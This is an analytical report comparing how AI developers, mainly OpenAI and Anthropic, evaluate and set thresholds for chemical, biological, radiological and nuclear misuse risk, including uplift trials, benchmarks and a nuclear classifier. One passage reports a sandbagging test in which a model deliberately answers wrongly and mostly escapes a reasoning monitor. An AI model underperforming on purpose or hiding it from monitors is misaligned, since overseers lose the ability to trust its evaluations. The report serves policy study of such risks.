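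The scenario also affects the comparison. Participants in the biological, chemical and radiological groups had $7,500 and aimed to harm at least 100 people at a public event. This target excludes pandemics, the usual reason for ranking biological threats first. The study therefore compares how much the model helps with attacks of roughly equal size, and doesn't show whether a little help with a pandemic would be worse than a lot of help with a radiological device.

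### Tests of knowledge and tests at the bench

Most developers can't afford to recruit 500 people for every model, and a list of questions is much cheaper. The 2024 Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark is a public set of multiple-choice questions that tests for knowledge related to dangerous work. It covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, but not nuclear topics. A developer who relies on it will have biological and chemical scores for each new model but no nuclear score.

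Secrecy would make a public nuclear version hard to write, but results from Gupta and colleagues suggest that a knowledge test would be a poor guide to the ranking anyway. Experts rated the model's help as expert-level about equally often in chemistry (69%) and on radiological topics (68%), yet it gave material uplift only for radiological plans. A model that explains two fields equally well may still help its users more in the field where ordinary searches are less useful.

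Gupta and colleagues also measured how often the model gave scientific instruction during a conversation, and found a rate of at least 96% in every domain. A conversation counted if it included one word associated with instructions, such as "steps", and one technical word, such as "gram". Almost any helpful conversation about science would meet that test, so the measure can't distinguish between the weapons.

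The most direct evidence about novices comes from laboratory work. In *Measuring mid-2025 LLM-assistance on novice performance in biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices, some with access to AI models and the others with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, which is four people and five people respectively if the groups were about equal in size.

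With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. For groups of 77 and 76, the usual approximation gives a standard error of

√(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) ≈ 0.038

or 3.8 percentage points. Two standard errors either side of the observed difference run from about 9 points worse with AI to about 6 points better. An improvement of 6 points would nearly double the success rate. Still, the trial does exclude the possibility that the models of mid-2025 turned most novices into competent laboratory workers. It also found modest benefits at intermediate steps, according to Gupta and colleagues.

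The result looks very different from one Arora and colleagues obtained the same year. Their 57 novices did biological tasks on a computer, and those with AI were about four times as accurate. The contrast fits the view that tacit knowledge still matters, because AI helped much more with handling information than with hands-on work. However, the two studies tested different tasks, and newer models might narrow the gap.

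No comparable laboratory trial seems to exist for chemical, radiological or nuclear work. Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier studies with human participants. Eight cover only biology, and a ninth is mainly about biology. The tenth, a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 experts, mixed all four domains and found no significant uplift. All the laboratory studies on the list were biological.

Researchers could use harmless stand-in tasks outside chemistry too. They could set exercises in safe radiation handling that use weak or simulated sources, or test parts of nuclear engineering.

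### Whether the evidence for biology is circular

One could object that this distribution of studies reinforces the ranking. Researchers test biology because it ranks first, and the worrying findings then justify both keeping it first and testing it again. Researchers test other weapons less often, so they have fewer findings that could move those weapons up the list.

Arithmetic alone can create such an effect. Imagine that biological and radiological weapons are equally worrying, and that any single test has a 20% chance of producing an alarming result. After eight biological tests, the chance of at least one alarming result is

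1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 83%

After one radiological test it is 20%. Someone who counted alarming headlines would conclude that biology was much more dangerous, although the two are assumed to be equally dangerous.

Some of the confidence that AI matters more for biology than for nuclear weapons may come from the volume of biological research rather than from any comparison of the two. The best available evidence for this is the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, which gave all four domains similar treatment and found the strongest signal in one that earlier studies had almost ignored. Expert surveys can't fully correct for the problem, because the experts read the same literature.

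But people worried about engineered pandemics before chatbots existed, for reasons that don't depend on any model's score, so biology's first place did not come from AI tests. Biological tests also haven't reliably produced alarm. RAND's red-team study found no measurable benefit from AI, and neither did the novice trial on its main measure. If testing automatically produced alarming findings, these large and careful studies should have produced them too.

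The objection therefore applies mainly to the claim that AI *helps* more with biological weapons than with chemical or radiological ones, because that claim needs a comparison that hardly anyone has made. It does little to weaken the claims that a pandemic is the worst outcome and that fissile material is hard to get.

Nuclear weapons are a less clear case because developers have done some of their work on them privately or published little detail about it. For example, OpenAI has used experts to test its models on nuclear topics, and Anthropic has built a classifier to detect dangerous nuclear conversations. There are fewer published studies on radiological and chemical weapons than on biology, and work on them lacks the secrecy that might conceal many more tests.

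Gupta and colleagues recommend that developers evaluate each domain separately, because a result in one doesn't predict the result in another. Bajema and Zarka similarly want regular tests of many models against a common baseline. Either approach would cost more than adding another biological benchmark, but it would also affect which safeguards developers strengthen. Amazon, for example, strengthened its radiological safeguards because its study included radiological weapons.

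## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in 2023. It lists the dangerous abilities the company would look for in its models and what it promised to do if a model had them. At first OpenAI put nuclear weapons in the same category as biological ones. In April 2025 it separated them and removed the nuclear threshold that would have obliged it to act. OpenAI explained this mostly by how hard the risk is to study and how hard a bomb is to build, and did not claim that a nuclear weapon would do less harm.

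### One category for four weapons

The 2023 framework had four tracked categories: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. Each had four levels of risk. OpenAI promised not to release a model whose risk was still High after safeguards, and to stop developing one whose risk was still Critical.

A model rated Low for CBRN risk was about as useful as a textbook or search engine. A Medium model helped experts make a known threat. A High model let anyone with basic training in a relevant field make a known threat, or helped an expert develop a new one. A Critical model let anyone make a known threat, let an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or could do all the engineering itself once connected to the right equipment.

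Each definition referred to "a CBRN threat", so one weapon was enough to raise the whole category:

category level = max(chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear)

The framework gave chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats a single combined rating, so the rating did not show how they ranked against each other. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI rated its model o3-mini Medium for CBRN before safeguards. Assuming that somebody had tested for nuclear risk, it was no higher than Medium, but it could have been Low.

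OpenAI grouped risks partly for operational efficiency and partly to keep the list short, not because it thought the weapons equally risky. It said it kept the categories on the list separate because models do not necessarily improve at the same rate in different fields. That reason applies as much to separating nuclear weapons from biological ones as to separating either from hacking, and OpenAI separated nuclear from biological weapons 16 months later.

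The 2023 document put biological and chemical risks first in a note on why the High level mattered. OpenAI wrote that a model that let people with basic training make these weapons would require drastic action, "especially for biological and chemical risks", because their material requirements were less demanding. The *International AI Safety Report* made the same argument 13 months later. For the Critical level, OpenAI compared a highly dangerous new threat to a pathogen in the most serious class used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and gave no nuclear example.

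OpenAI also modeled its tests on biology. In a sample scorecard, it sketched an experiment in which people with biology doctorates would write instructions for developing a biological agent, some with a search engine alone and some with GPT as well. It added that the result also held for chemical, nuclear and radiological specialists. Although the results were imaginary, with an X in place of every figure, the sketch shows how little thought had gone into nuclear testing, since it gave the nuclear specialists no task of their own.

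OpenAI later tested nuclear and radiological knowledge in o1, a 2024 model. For the system card, nine specialists probed a version without safety training, so that refusals would not hide this knowledge. They did not measure uplift, and classification rules limited what they could examine.

Biological testing had no such obstacle, and the government helped with it openly. NIST reported that when the US and British AI safety institutes ran their own tests of o1, specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the American work on biology. Equivalent nuclear tests would presumably need the Department of Energy's help, and much of the result would be secret.

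### The split of April 2025

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, and three tracked categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework. Nuclear and radiological capabilities became one of five new "research categories", which also include sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test.

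The two groups of weapons now have quite different rules.

| | Biological and chemical (tracked) | Nuclear and radiological (research) |
|---|---|---|
| Ability of concern | High: gives novices enough help to create known threats. Critical: helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole making of a biological threat without people | Enables a radiological threat, or enables or greatly speeds up the development of or access to a nuclear one, undetected |
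| Baseline for comparison | Tools available in 2021 | None stated |
| Response | High: security controls, and misuse safeguards before release. Critical: no further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Heighten safeguards and consider further action, consulting the US government and allowing for the handling of classified information |
| Testing | With each release that the framework covers | OpenAI will work towards rigorous tests |
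| Publication | Test results for major releases | Summaries of findings, where feasible |

The nuclear definition is broader than the biological one. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry concerns novices, whom it defines as people with a basic relevant technical background, but the nuclear definition has no such limit. Speeding up a weapon's development without detection sounds more like a government's secret programme than a terrorist plot, so OpenAI at least named the danger that most public assessments leave out. But it set no level at which a model would count as having this ability, and it lists only a "potential" response.

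Under the 2023 rules, a High rating on nuclear weapons alone would have stopped a release until OpenAI had reduced the risk. Since April 2025, the framework has not required OpenAI to hold back a model because of its nuclear knowledge. OpenAI can still do so, and it says it trains its models to refuse high-risk questions about building weapons and tests whether they do. Refusal tests are a useful measure of that safeguard, but they don't show what a user who got around it would get from the model.

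Within the tracked category, OpenAI ranks biology above chemistry. In a footnote, it commits to safeguards against both but gives priority to biological tests, because biological threats have the higher potential severity, and uses those tests as indicators for the whole category. OpenAI therefore relies mostly on biological tests to decide whether a model has reached the threshold for chemical weapons. A model could become much better at chemistry without being flagged if it stayed weak at biology, though this may be unlikely because general-purpose models tend to improve at both. In the 2023 version, a model that could make any CBRN threat without human help would have reached the Critical level, but version 2 mentions only biological threats at that level.

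### OpenAI's reasons for moving nuclear weapons

OpenAI explained the move in a note after its list of research categories. It wrote that basic information on nuclear weapon design is public, but that building a working weapon takes much more information and expertise, which is classified. It also cited physical barriers, such as fissile material, specialised equipment and ballistics. Because of the resources required and the legal controls on information and equipment, it said, nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. OpenAI promised to consult US national security officials on how to assess the risk.

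The physical barriers suggest that the nuclear risk is low, at least from people without a state's facilities, while classification suggests only that OpenAI can't determine how high the risk is. If OpenAI had relied on the barriers alone, it could have set a threshold and reported that its models were far below it. It set no threshold, which suggests that classification mattered more.

The reasons also fit nuclear weapons much better than radiological ones, which need neither fissile material nor a secret design. OpenAI called radiological risks "related but distinct" but gave no separate reason for moving them. It said that it would study nuclear risks first, because they were likely to be substantially more severe, and that this work would inform its work on radiological risks.

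OpenAI uses severity to rank biological threats above chemical ones and nuclear threats above radiological ones, but not to compare biological weapons with nuclear ones. If it did, nuclear weapons would probably not be in a lower category than chemical weapons.

### The five criteria applied to a nuclear threat

In version 2, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's post announcing the change, describes the research categories as areas that do not yet meet these criteria. OpenAI never said which criterion nuclear capabilities fail, so the explanation that follows is inferred from the wording of the criteria.

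Under the Preparedness Framework, a risk is plausible if someone can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI would enable severe harm. This criterion is easy to meet because the pathway doesn't have to be likely. Nuclear capabilities probably meet it, mainly because a model might help engineers working for a state that already has fissile material.

A risk is measurable only if tests can closely track its potential for harm, and this is the criterion that nuclear risk most likely fails. OpenAI says that research categories either need more work before anyone can rigorously measure them or do no direct harm but could undermine safeguards. Nuclear weapons do direct harm, so only the first description fits. The note on classification also supports this explanation.

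A failure of this kind depends on who is measuring. OpenAI might be able to construct or adopt a test through a partnership like Anthropic's with the NNSA, and the criterion allows for either. It is also unclear how much secret information a useful test would need. OpenAI accepts the biological tests as indicators even though they do not cover every step of making a weapon.

Severity is the easiest of the five criteria for nuclear weapons to meet. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, and one nuclear bomb in a city would far exceed that. A radiological device might not reach either threshold. In a bad case it could, more likely through the cost of contamination than through the number of casualties.

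An outcome is "net new" if it was not already possible without frontier AI, using tools such as those available in 2021. OpenAI takes into account the scale, the kind of attacker and the cost. No terrorist group has built a nuclear bomb, so a bomb built by one with AI's help would be new. States have been building them since 1945, so a state programme would qualify only if AI made it much cheaper or enabled a government that could not otherwise have built a bomb to do so. Radiological weapons seem least likely to meet the criterion, since attackers could already use radioactive material in 2021.

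Harm is instantaneous or irremediable if people feel it as soon as the outcome occurs or if nobody has a feasible way to prevent it after that. A nuclear explosion clearly meets this criterion, even if years pass between the AI's advice and the explosion, because the criterion concerns only the harm after the event. Radioactive contamination is a less clear case because authorities can move people away and clean up some of it.

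Measurability may not be the only difficulty, because a single scenario ought to meet all five criteria. A terrorist bomb is clearly net new but barely plausible, while a state programme is quite plausible but doubtfully net new. A biological scenario can be both, because a novice who makes a known pathogen with a model's help is doing something novices could not do in 2021, and the materials are not an overwhelming obstacle. OpenAI could therefore defend its decision even if the government gave it every secret it asked for, but the defence would depend on how much cheaper or faster AI makes a state's programme, and nobody has published an estimate of that.

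The criteria lead to nearly the opposite result for radiological weapons. The experiment by Gupta and colleagues suggests that a company can measure this risk reasonably well with public knowledge, but the risk's severity and novelty are in doubt. If OpenAI keeps radiological weapons in the same research category as nuclear ones, it should do so for those two reasons, neither of which appears in its note.

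### Outside reactions

Few outsiders took much notice of the nuclear change. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), published in Fortune, led with the news that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The Decoder, an AI news site, gave autonomous replication, sandbagging and bypassing safety mechanisms as examples of the research categories, but did not include nuclear weapons.

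In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic writing for AI Lab Watch thought the new version was clearly better than the old one but "totally inadequate", especially on the danger that a model might act against its developers' wishes. The critic had no opinion on narrowing CBRN to biology and chemistry, and thought the new research categories seemed good.

Two of the critic's smaller points matter more to the nuclear question than that verdict does. OpenAI's promise to publish test results mentions only tracked categories, and it is not clear whether or when the company will measure the research categories. The text of version 2 supports both points. Because OpenAI has not promised to test for nuclear risk or to publish the results, outsiders cannot tell whether its research on nuclear risk is making progress.

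The critic also found the High threshold for biology and chemistry vague because OpenAI does not say whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them, a 10,000-fold difference. Having a threshold is therefore less useful than it seems, though even a vague one requires OpenAI to make a decision and explain it.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also argues that the stakes for biology and chemistry are lower as long as a model runs on the developer's own servers, because small-scale misuse will probably happen first, and the developer can notice it and withdraw the model. This is reasonable for chemical attacks, which can be small, but less reassuring for a contagious pathogen, because the first successful attack might be a large one. A secret nuclear programme would give the developer longer to notice, but a government's engineers could ask questions that look like ordinary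 physics or metallurgy.

### What happened once biology had a threshold

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas such as biology. By July it had switched on its High safeguards for biology. Under its own rules, it had to do so once it could no longer be confident that a model fell below the threshold for them. Such safeguards can include training a model to refuse, monitoring its use, blocking dangerous answers and limiting some abilities to vetted users.

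OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) uses four tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting as indicators for the High level. In one, the model answers 322 questions, some with pictures, about virology experiments that have gone wrong. Thirty-six expert virologists averaged 22.1%, and OpenAI set the threshold at 31%, roughly the score of an expert who does better than four-fifths of the others. Astra scored 55.8%. On another test, made up of 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, Astra scored 41.4%, below the threshold of 54%.

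Safety training can make such scores misleadingly low, because refusals are marked wrong. OpenAI therefore also calculates scores with refusals counted as correct, which gives a cautious upper estimate. This raises Astra's virology score to 63.1% and its protocol score to 45.4%, which is still below the indicator. Astra passed the indicator on three of the four tests. OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution, but acknowledged that laboratory studies with real novices might change that conclusion. Astra did not pass the threshold on any of four biological design tests meant to show whether a model had reached the Critical level.

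This evidence does not prove that Astra would enable a novice to make a weapon. OpenAI says two of the three tests Astra passed may have become too easy to be informative. But with a threshold in place, mixed evidence was enough for OpenAI to keep the safeguards on.

OpenAI's summary of the Astra results gives a level for each tracked category: Critical for cybersecurity, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for self-improvement. It gives no level for nuclear and radiological capabilities, for which the framework defines none. One of OpenAI's tests of jailbreak resistance used prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity.

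Sandbagging is also a research category, yet OpenAI reported on it in detail in a system card. When researchers told Astra to do badly on the WMDP benchmark, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read the model's reasoning flagged fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. Secrecy is a good reason to withhold some nuclear results, but OpenAI could report in similar detail on nuclear questions that use only public information.

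### The Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026 OpenAI grouped all four kinds of weapon together again, this time for legal reasons, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The document describes how the company meets its duties under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and that the new document applies the relevant parts of it to specific regulations.

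The new document defines CBRN risk broadly, including accidents as well as attacks, and everything from the design and acquisition of weapons or materials to their use. Its threshold for harm is far lower than the one in OpenAI's framework.

| OpenAI document | Harm that counts | Nuclear and radiological weapons | Threshold naming them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework, 2023 | Severe harm or death of many people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Tracked, as part of CBRN | Yes, as part of CBRN |
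| Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Research category | None |
| Frontier Governance Framework, 2026 | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in losses, from one incident | Covered, as part of CBRN | None |

The company sorts models into three tiers of CBRN risk. A Tier 1 model gives little advantage over public information, gives minor uplift, or lowers barriers for experts. Tiers 2 and 3 repeat version 2's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. Tier 2 names only biological and chemical threats. One clause in Tier 3, about helping an expert develop a highly dangerous "novel threat vector", is not limited to biology, but its example is a pathogen, and an ordinary nuclear weapon is not novel. A model that gave a state's engineers substantial help with a standard nuclear bomb design would therefore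 be hard to place above Tier 1.

OpenAI added no threshold for nuclear risk and described no test for it. It repeated its earlier points about classified expertise and physical barriers, and promised to keep developing threat models and consulting national security officials. It also wrote that it mainly builds safeguards against biological and chemical threats. It said it estimates the severity and probability of harm from CBRN risks, but gave no estimate for any of the four types of weapon.

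The lower threshold for harm makes the gap harder to defend, especially for radiological weapons. The best reason for not tracking them in 2025 was that an attack might not kill thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The 2026 definition would cover an attack that killed 51 people, or one that killed nobody but left a billion dollars' worth of property unusable, which a radiological device could plausibly do.

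OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. This precaution is meant for inconclusive tests, and by the company's own account its nuclear tests can only be inconclusive. But OpenAI has no nuclear threshold, so it can't apply the precaution to nuclear weapons. It could reply that such caution is excessive because fissile material is scarce, but that addresses only the worry about terrorists seeking a nuclear bomb.

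No later version of the Preparedness Framework seems to have changed this by September 2026. When OpenAI explained Astra's cybersecurity rating that month, it described the Critical threshold in nearly the same words as version 2, and Astra's ratings covered the same three tracked categories. In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level.

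## Anthropic's safety policy and system cards

OpenAI removed nuclear weapons from its threshold in April 2025 and published its reasons. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, kept chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in its threshold until February 2026. But when one of its models came close to that threshold in May 2025, Anthropic had run its own tests only for biological weapons. It relied on government partners for the other three and published no nuclear results.

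### A threshold for four weapons

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Under the policy's if-then commitments, Anthropic has to introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and model theft if a model exceeds a given level of ability. Each set of safeguards is an AI Safety Level, or ASL. The company defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely blank, because it could not yet tell what far more capable models would need. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic's post announcing a rewrite, gives two examples of dangerous weapons-related abilities in its review of the first policy, and both are biological.

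Version 2.0 of the policy, from October 2024, set a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commentary, quotes the definition, under which a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly "assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in getting, making or using a CBRN weapon. The model's help was compared with what the same people could do using the online resources of 2023. They were assumed to have funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start.

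The definition covered four types of weapon but suited some much better than others. A group of science graduates with money, a year and a capable model might make progress on a chemical or biological weapon. They would still have no fissile material, so nuclear weapons could almost never be the reason a model crossed the threshold. Radiological material is easier to get, so radiological weapons could be.

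In March 2025 Anthropic added a higher threshold, for models that could "substantially uplift the development capabilities of moderately resourced state programs" (Anthropic 2026, list of versions). Nuclear weapons matter much more at this level, because a government may already have fissile material. Most public assessments leave out help to state programmes, so Anthropic's written policy went further than almost anyone else's.

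The lower threshold became a little narrower at about the same time. The 2024 definition covered "obtaining, producing, or deploying" a weapon, so help with one stage could have been enough. In the Claude Opus 4 system card, published in May 2025, Anthropic instead wrote "create/obtain and deploy", which seems to require help with the whole process. A model that only helped a smuggler find fissile material would arguably have met the first definition but not the second.

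### Who tested Claude Opus 4, and for what

The Opus 4 card is the clearest public record of how Anthropic applied a four-weapon threshold.

| Weapon | Who assessed the risk | What Anthropic published |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Anthropic, with outside specialists | Ten evaluations, most with scores |
| Chemical | The British and American AI institutes | No results |
| Radiological and nuclear | The NNSA, the US nuclear weapons agency | No results |

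Anthropic explicitly ranked biological weapons above chemical ones based on severity. It wrote that it focused mainly on "biological risks with the largest consequences, such as pandemics". It ran no chemical tests of its own because it was prioritizing biology, though it had some safeguards against chemical misuse.

Severity does not put biological weapons above nuclear ones, since nuclear weapons can also have very large consequences. In a post about its nuclear work that August, Anthropic said it left nuclear risk to the government because information about nuclear weapons is so sensitive that a private company would find the risk hard to evaluate alone. Neither document relies on the scarcity of fissile material, the argument that the *International AI Safety Report* and OpenAI both use. Anthropic may well accept that argument, but its published reasons, severity for biology and secrecy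 for nuclear weapons, do not establish which of the two ranks higher.

The company also said it tests for long tasks that demand knowledge and skill, often fail, and tend to have one or more bottlenecks. A language model could plausibly help with such tasks. Much of the work in a nuclear programme also fits this description, though fissile material remains the main obstacle for most groups.

### The biological uplift trial

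Anthropic's most direct test of Opus 4 was a controlled trial with groups of 8 to 10 people. Each participant had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other participants also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric covering the key steps.

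The control group scored 25% on average, give or take 13 points. Participants with Opus 4 scored 63%, also give or take 13, and those with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%, give or take 11. Anthropic defines uplift here as the ratio of the two averages, so

uplift = score with the model ÷ score without it

which it reports as 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4. For the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 the ratio had been 1.53. Every participant's plan, with or without a model, contained at least one critical failure.

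Anthropic's threat analysis treated a ratio of 2.8 or less as acceptable risk and a ratio of 5 or more as significant additional risk. Opus 4 was just inside the acceptable range, but the ratio is very uncertain because the groups were so small. For instance, true averages of 20% and 60% are well within the stated margins and would give a ratio of 3.

No model could have reached the upper line, a ratio of 5, because the control group scored 25% and even a perfect score would give a ratio of only 4. Anthropic offered an alternative line, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means a gap of 80 percentage points between the groups, no model could have reached that either, because the largest possible gap was 75. The trial could show that Opus 4 was near the lower line, but it was poorly suited to showing that any model had reached the upper one.

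Two days is also much shorter than the year that the 2024 threshold allowed. Anthropic acknowledged that written plans are much weaker evidence than a real attempt, which also depends on tacit knowledge, access to materials and persistence. It said it didn't know how uplift in a trial translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates came from a probabilistic model.

### Stronger safeguards without proof

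The other biological tests of Opus 4 gave mixed results.

| Test | Anthropic's line | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First long virology task | Below 50% rules ASL-3 out, above 80% rules it in | 83% |
| Second long virology task | The same | 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above the line |
| Questions on biological weapons | As good as experts on 27 of 33 | Better than experts on 17 of 33 |
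| Evading DNA screening | A viable design that evades several screening methods | No design that was both viable and evasive |

The 83% was the best of five attempts. Anthropic gave the virology questions little weight because the older Sonnet 3.7 had also outscored the experts on them, and it considered the human grading of the weapons questions unreliable. Deloitte's specialists questioned the models for three days and found that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk at some steps toward a weapon but still made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

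Anthropic treats a low score on an easy test as enough to rule out a dangerous ability, but ruling one in takes harder and more expensive work, usually with human participants. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule this out, so it released the model under ASL-3 as a "precautionary, provisional action". Sonnet 4 stayed at ASL-2.

The threshold covered CBRN weapons as a whole, but the doubt arose over biology, and the new safeguards focused particularly on biology. In October 2024 Anthropic had planned its ASL-3 safeguards for all four kinds of weapon. By February 2026 it described the ASL-3 rules on releasing a model as "primarily" about chemical and biological weapons.

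This precaution works only if there is a test that a model can fail. Anthropic had ten biological evaluations, and a few ambiguous scores were enough to trigger stronger safeguards. For nuclear risk, it had only the information the NNSA chose to share. The card's statement about the higher threshold has the same weakness. Anthropic believed its models were far from being able to substantially help a state's CBRN programme, but all three evaluations it lists for that level are biological. It is not publicly known whether the NNSA had reached the same conclusion about a state's nuclear programme.

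### The partnership with the NNSA

The Opus 4 card dates Anthropic's formal partnership with the NNSA to February 2024, but the August 2025 post dates it to April 2024. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, though the earlier date may be when an agreement was made and the later one when testing began.

NNSA staff red-teamed Claude models in a secure environment to test them for nuclear and radiological risk. To protect secret information, the NNSA gave Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, so Anthropic does not know exactly which answers worried the NNSA, if any did. Anthropic does not publish the results. This testing was separate from the Energy Department's classified assessment of AI risks, though specialists at the department did both.

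Such an arrangement avoids the secrecy problem that OpenAI cited when it removed its nuclear threshold. But if the NNSA told Anthropic that a model was safe, the public would have to trust the agency's unpublished opinion, passed on by the company that wanted to release the model.

### The nuclear classifier

After a year of red-teaming, the two organisations began to build a classifier as a safeguard. A classifier is an AI system that sorts conversations into categories. This one, which Anthropic announced in August 2025, is meant to separate dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy.

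The NNSA could not show Anthropic its classified knowledge, and Anthropic could not show the NNSA private conversations. The NNSA therefore wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level it could share, and Anthropic built the classifier from that list. To test it, Anthropic generated artificial prompts, some dangerous and some harmless, and sent the classifier's scores to the NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. The two sides repeated this cycle to make the classifier more precise. The tests used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

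Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These three figures reveal the make-up of the test set. If c is the share of prompts that were dangerous, then

0.948 × c + 1 × (1 − c) = 0.962

which gives a c of about 0.73. In a set of 300 prompts, about 220 would have been dangerous and 80 harmless, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the dangerous ones.

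Eighty harmless prompts are too few to establish a very low false-alarm rate. With no errors in 80 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 4%. Nearly all conversations in real use are harmless, so even a low rate can produce far more false alarms than correct detections. If 10 of 100,000 conversations on nuclear subjects were dangerous and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would catch 9 or 10 real cases and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

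When Anthropic ran the classifier on a portion of live Claude traffic, it raised false alarms on some conversations that were only about events in the Middle East, which had put nuclear weapons in the news. A second system, which summarises groups of flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught dangerous prompts sent by Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic says the classifier performed well on live traffic but gives no detection rate for that traffic.

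#### What a safeguard without a score indicates

Nuclear risk got its own safeguard although nobody had published any measure of how much Claude could help with a nuclear weapon. Biology followed the usual order, with stronger safeguards added after worrying scores.

The NNSA's testers may have found something alarming, but Anthropic had other reasons to build the classifier. Anthropic calls nuclear conversations "rare but high-stakes", and a severe enough outcome can justify a modest precaution even when its probability is tiny. A nuclear filter would probably interfere with little legitimate work. The company also presented the project as a model of cooperation between companies and government, and offered to share the approach with competitors through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

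The classifier is good evidence that Anthropic and the NNSA did not consider the nuclear risk negligible, but we can infer little from it about where they ranked that risk. In August 2025 Anthropic called the classifier an experimental addition that monitored a percentage of traffic, while Anthropic's main protections against biological misuse included filters that block dangerous content as the model produces it.

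The partnership covered radiological weapons, but Anthropic describes the classifier as a detector of nuclear weapons queries and never mentions dirty bombs. In the experiment by Gupta and colleagues, radiological attacks were the only area where a model gave material uplift, so they seem to deserve at least as much attention from a filter as nuclear attacks.

More detail may not become public. The Frontier Model Forum's group on AI and nuclear risk warns on its page, *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, that publications on making nuclear or radiological threats can create "information and attention hazards". A publication creates an attention hazard when it draws attackers' notice to an idea they might otherwise have overlooked. The group will publish only after domain experts have reviewed the material, so the shortage of public nuclear research is partly a deliberate choice by the industry.

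### How nuclear weapons left the policy

The change came with version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic published earlier that month, still had a heading for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the new version commits Anthropic to at least ASL-3 protections when a model reaches the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

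| In effect from | Lower weapons threshold | Higher weapons threshold | Weapons covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Significant help to people with basic STEM backgrounds | None | All four |
| March 2025 | Much the same | Substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes | All four |
| February 2026 | CB-1: much the same, for known weapons | CB-2: help to moderately resourced teams with expert backing, for novel weapons | Chemical and biological |
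| May 2026 | CB-1 | CB-2: the model can stand in for world-leading specialists | Chemical and biological |

Neither the post announcing version 3.0 nor Anthropic's list of versions gives a reason for dropping nuclear and radiological weapons. The post doesn't mention them. The closest thing to an explanation is a general statement in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that the document concentrates on the "catastrophic risks we prioritize most". Read literally, this implies that Anthropic ranks nuclear weapons below those risks. But Anthropic also says that the policy doesn't cover every risk it considers important, and the company has a separate framework for its legal duties in California and the European Union.

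The post contains an argument that could explain why Anthropic dropped the threshold for state programmes. Anthropic thought that keeping governments from misusing its models would be difficult or impossible for one company, and it wanted commitments it could keep on its own. A promise about foreign nuclear programmes would be a natural one to give up. This is an inference, however, and it does not explain why Anthropic removed radiological weapons from the lower threshold, which concerned people with few resources.

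The new name describes Anthropic's testing more accurately, since the tests it ran on Opus 4 for the CBRN threshold were all biological. But the old threshold would have required Anthropic to act if the NNSA warned that a model gave serious help with a nuclear weapon. That warning would not cross any of the new weapons thresholds, so they would not require a response. Anthropic could still choose to respond, and in April 2026 it added a clarification that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit.

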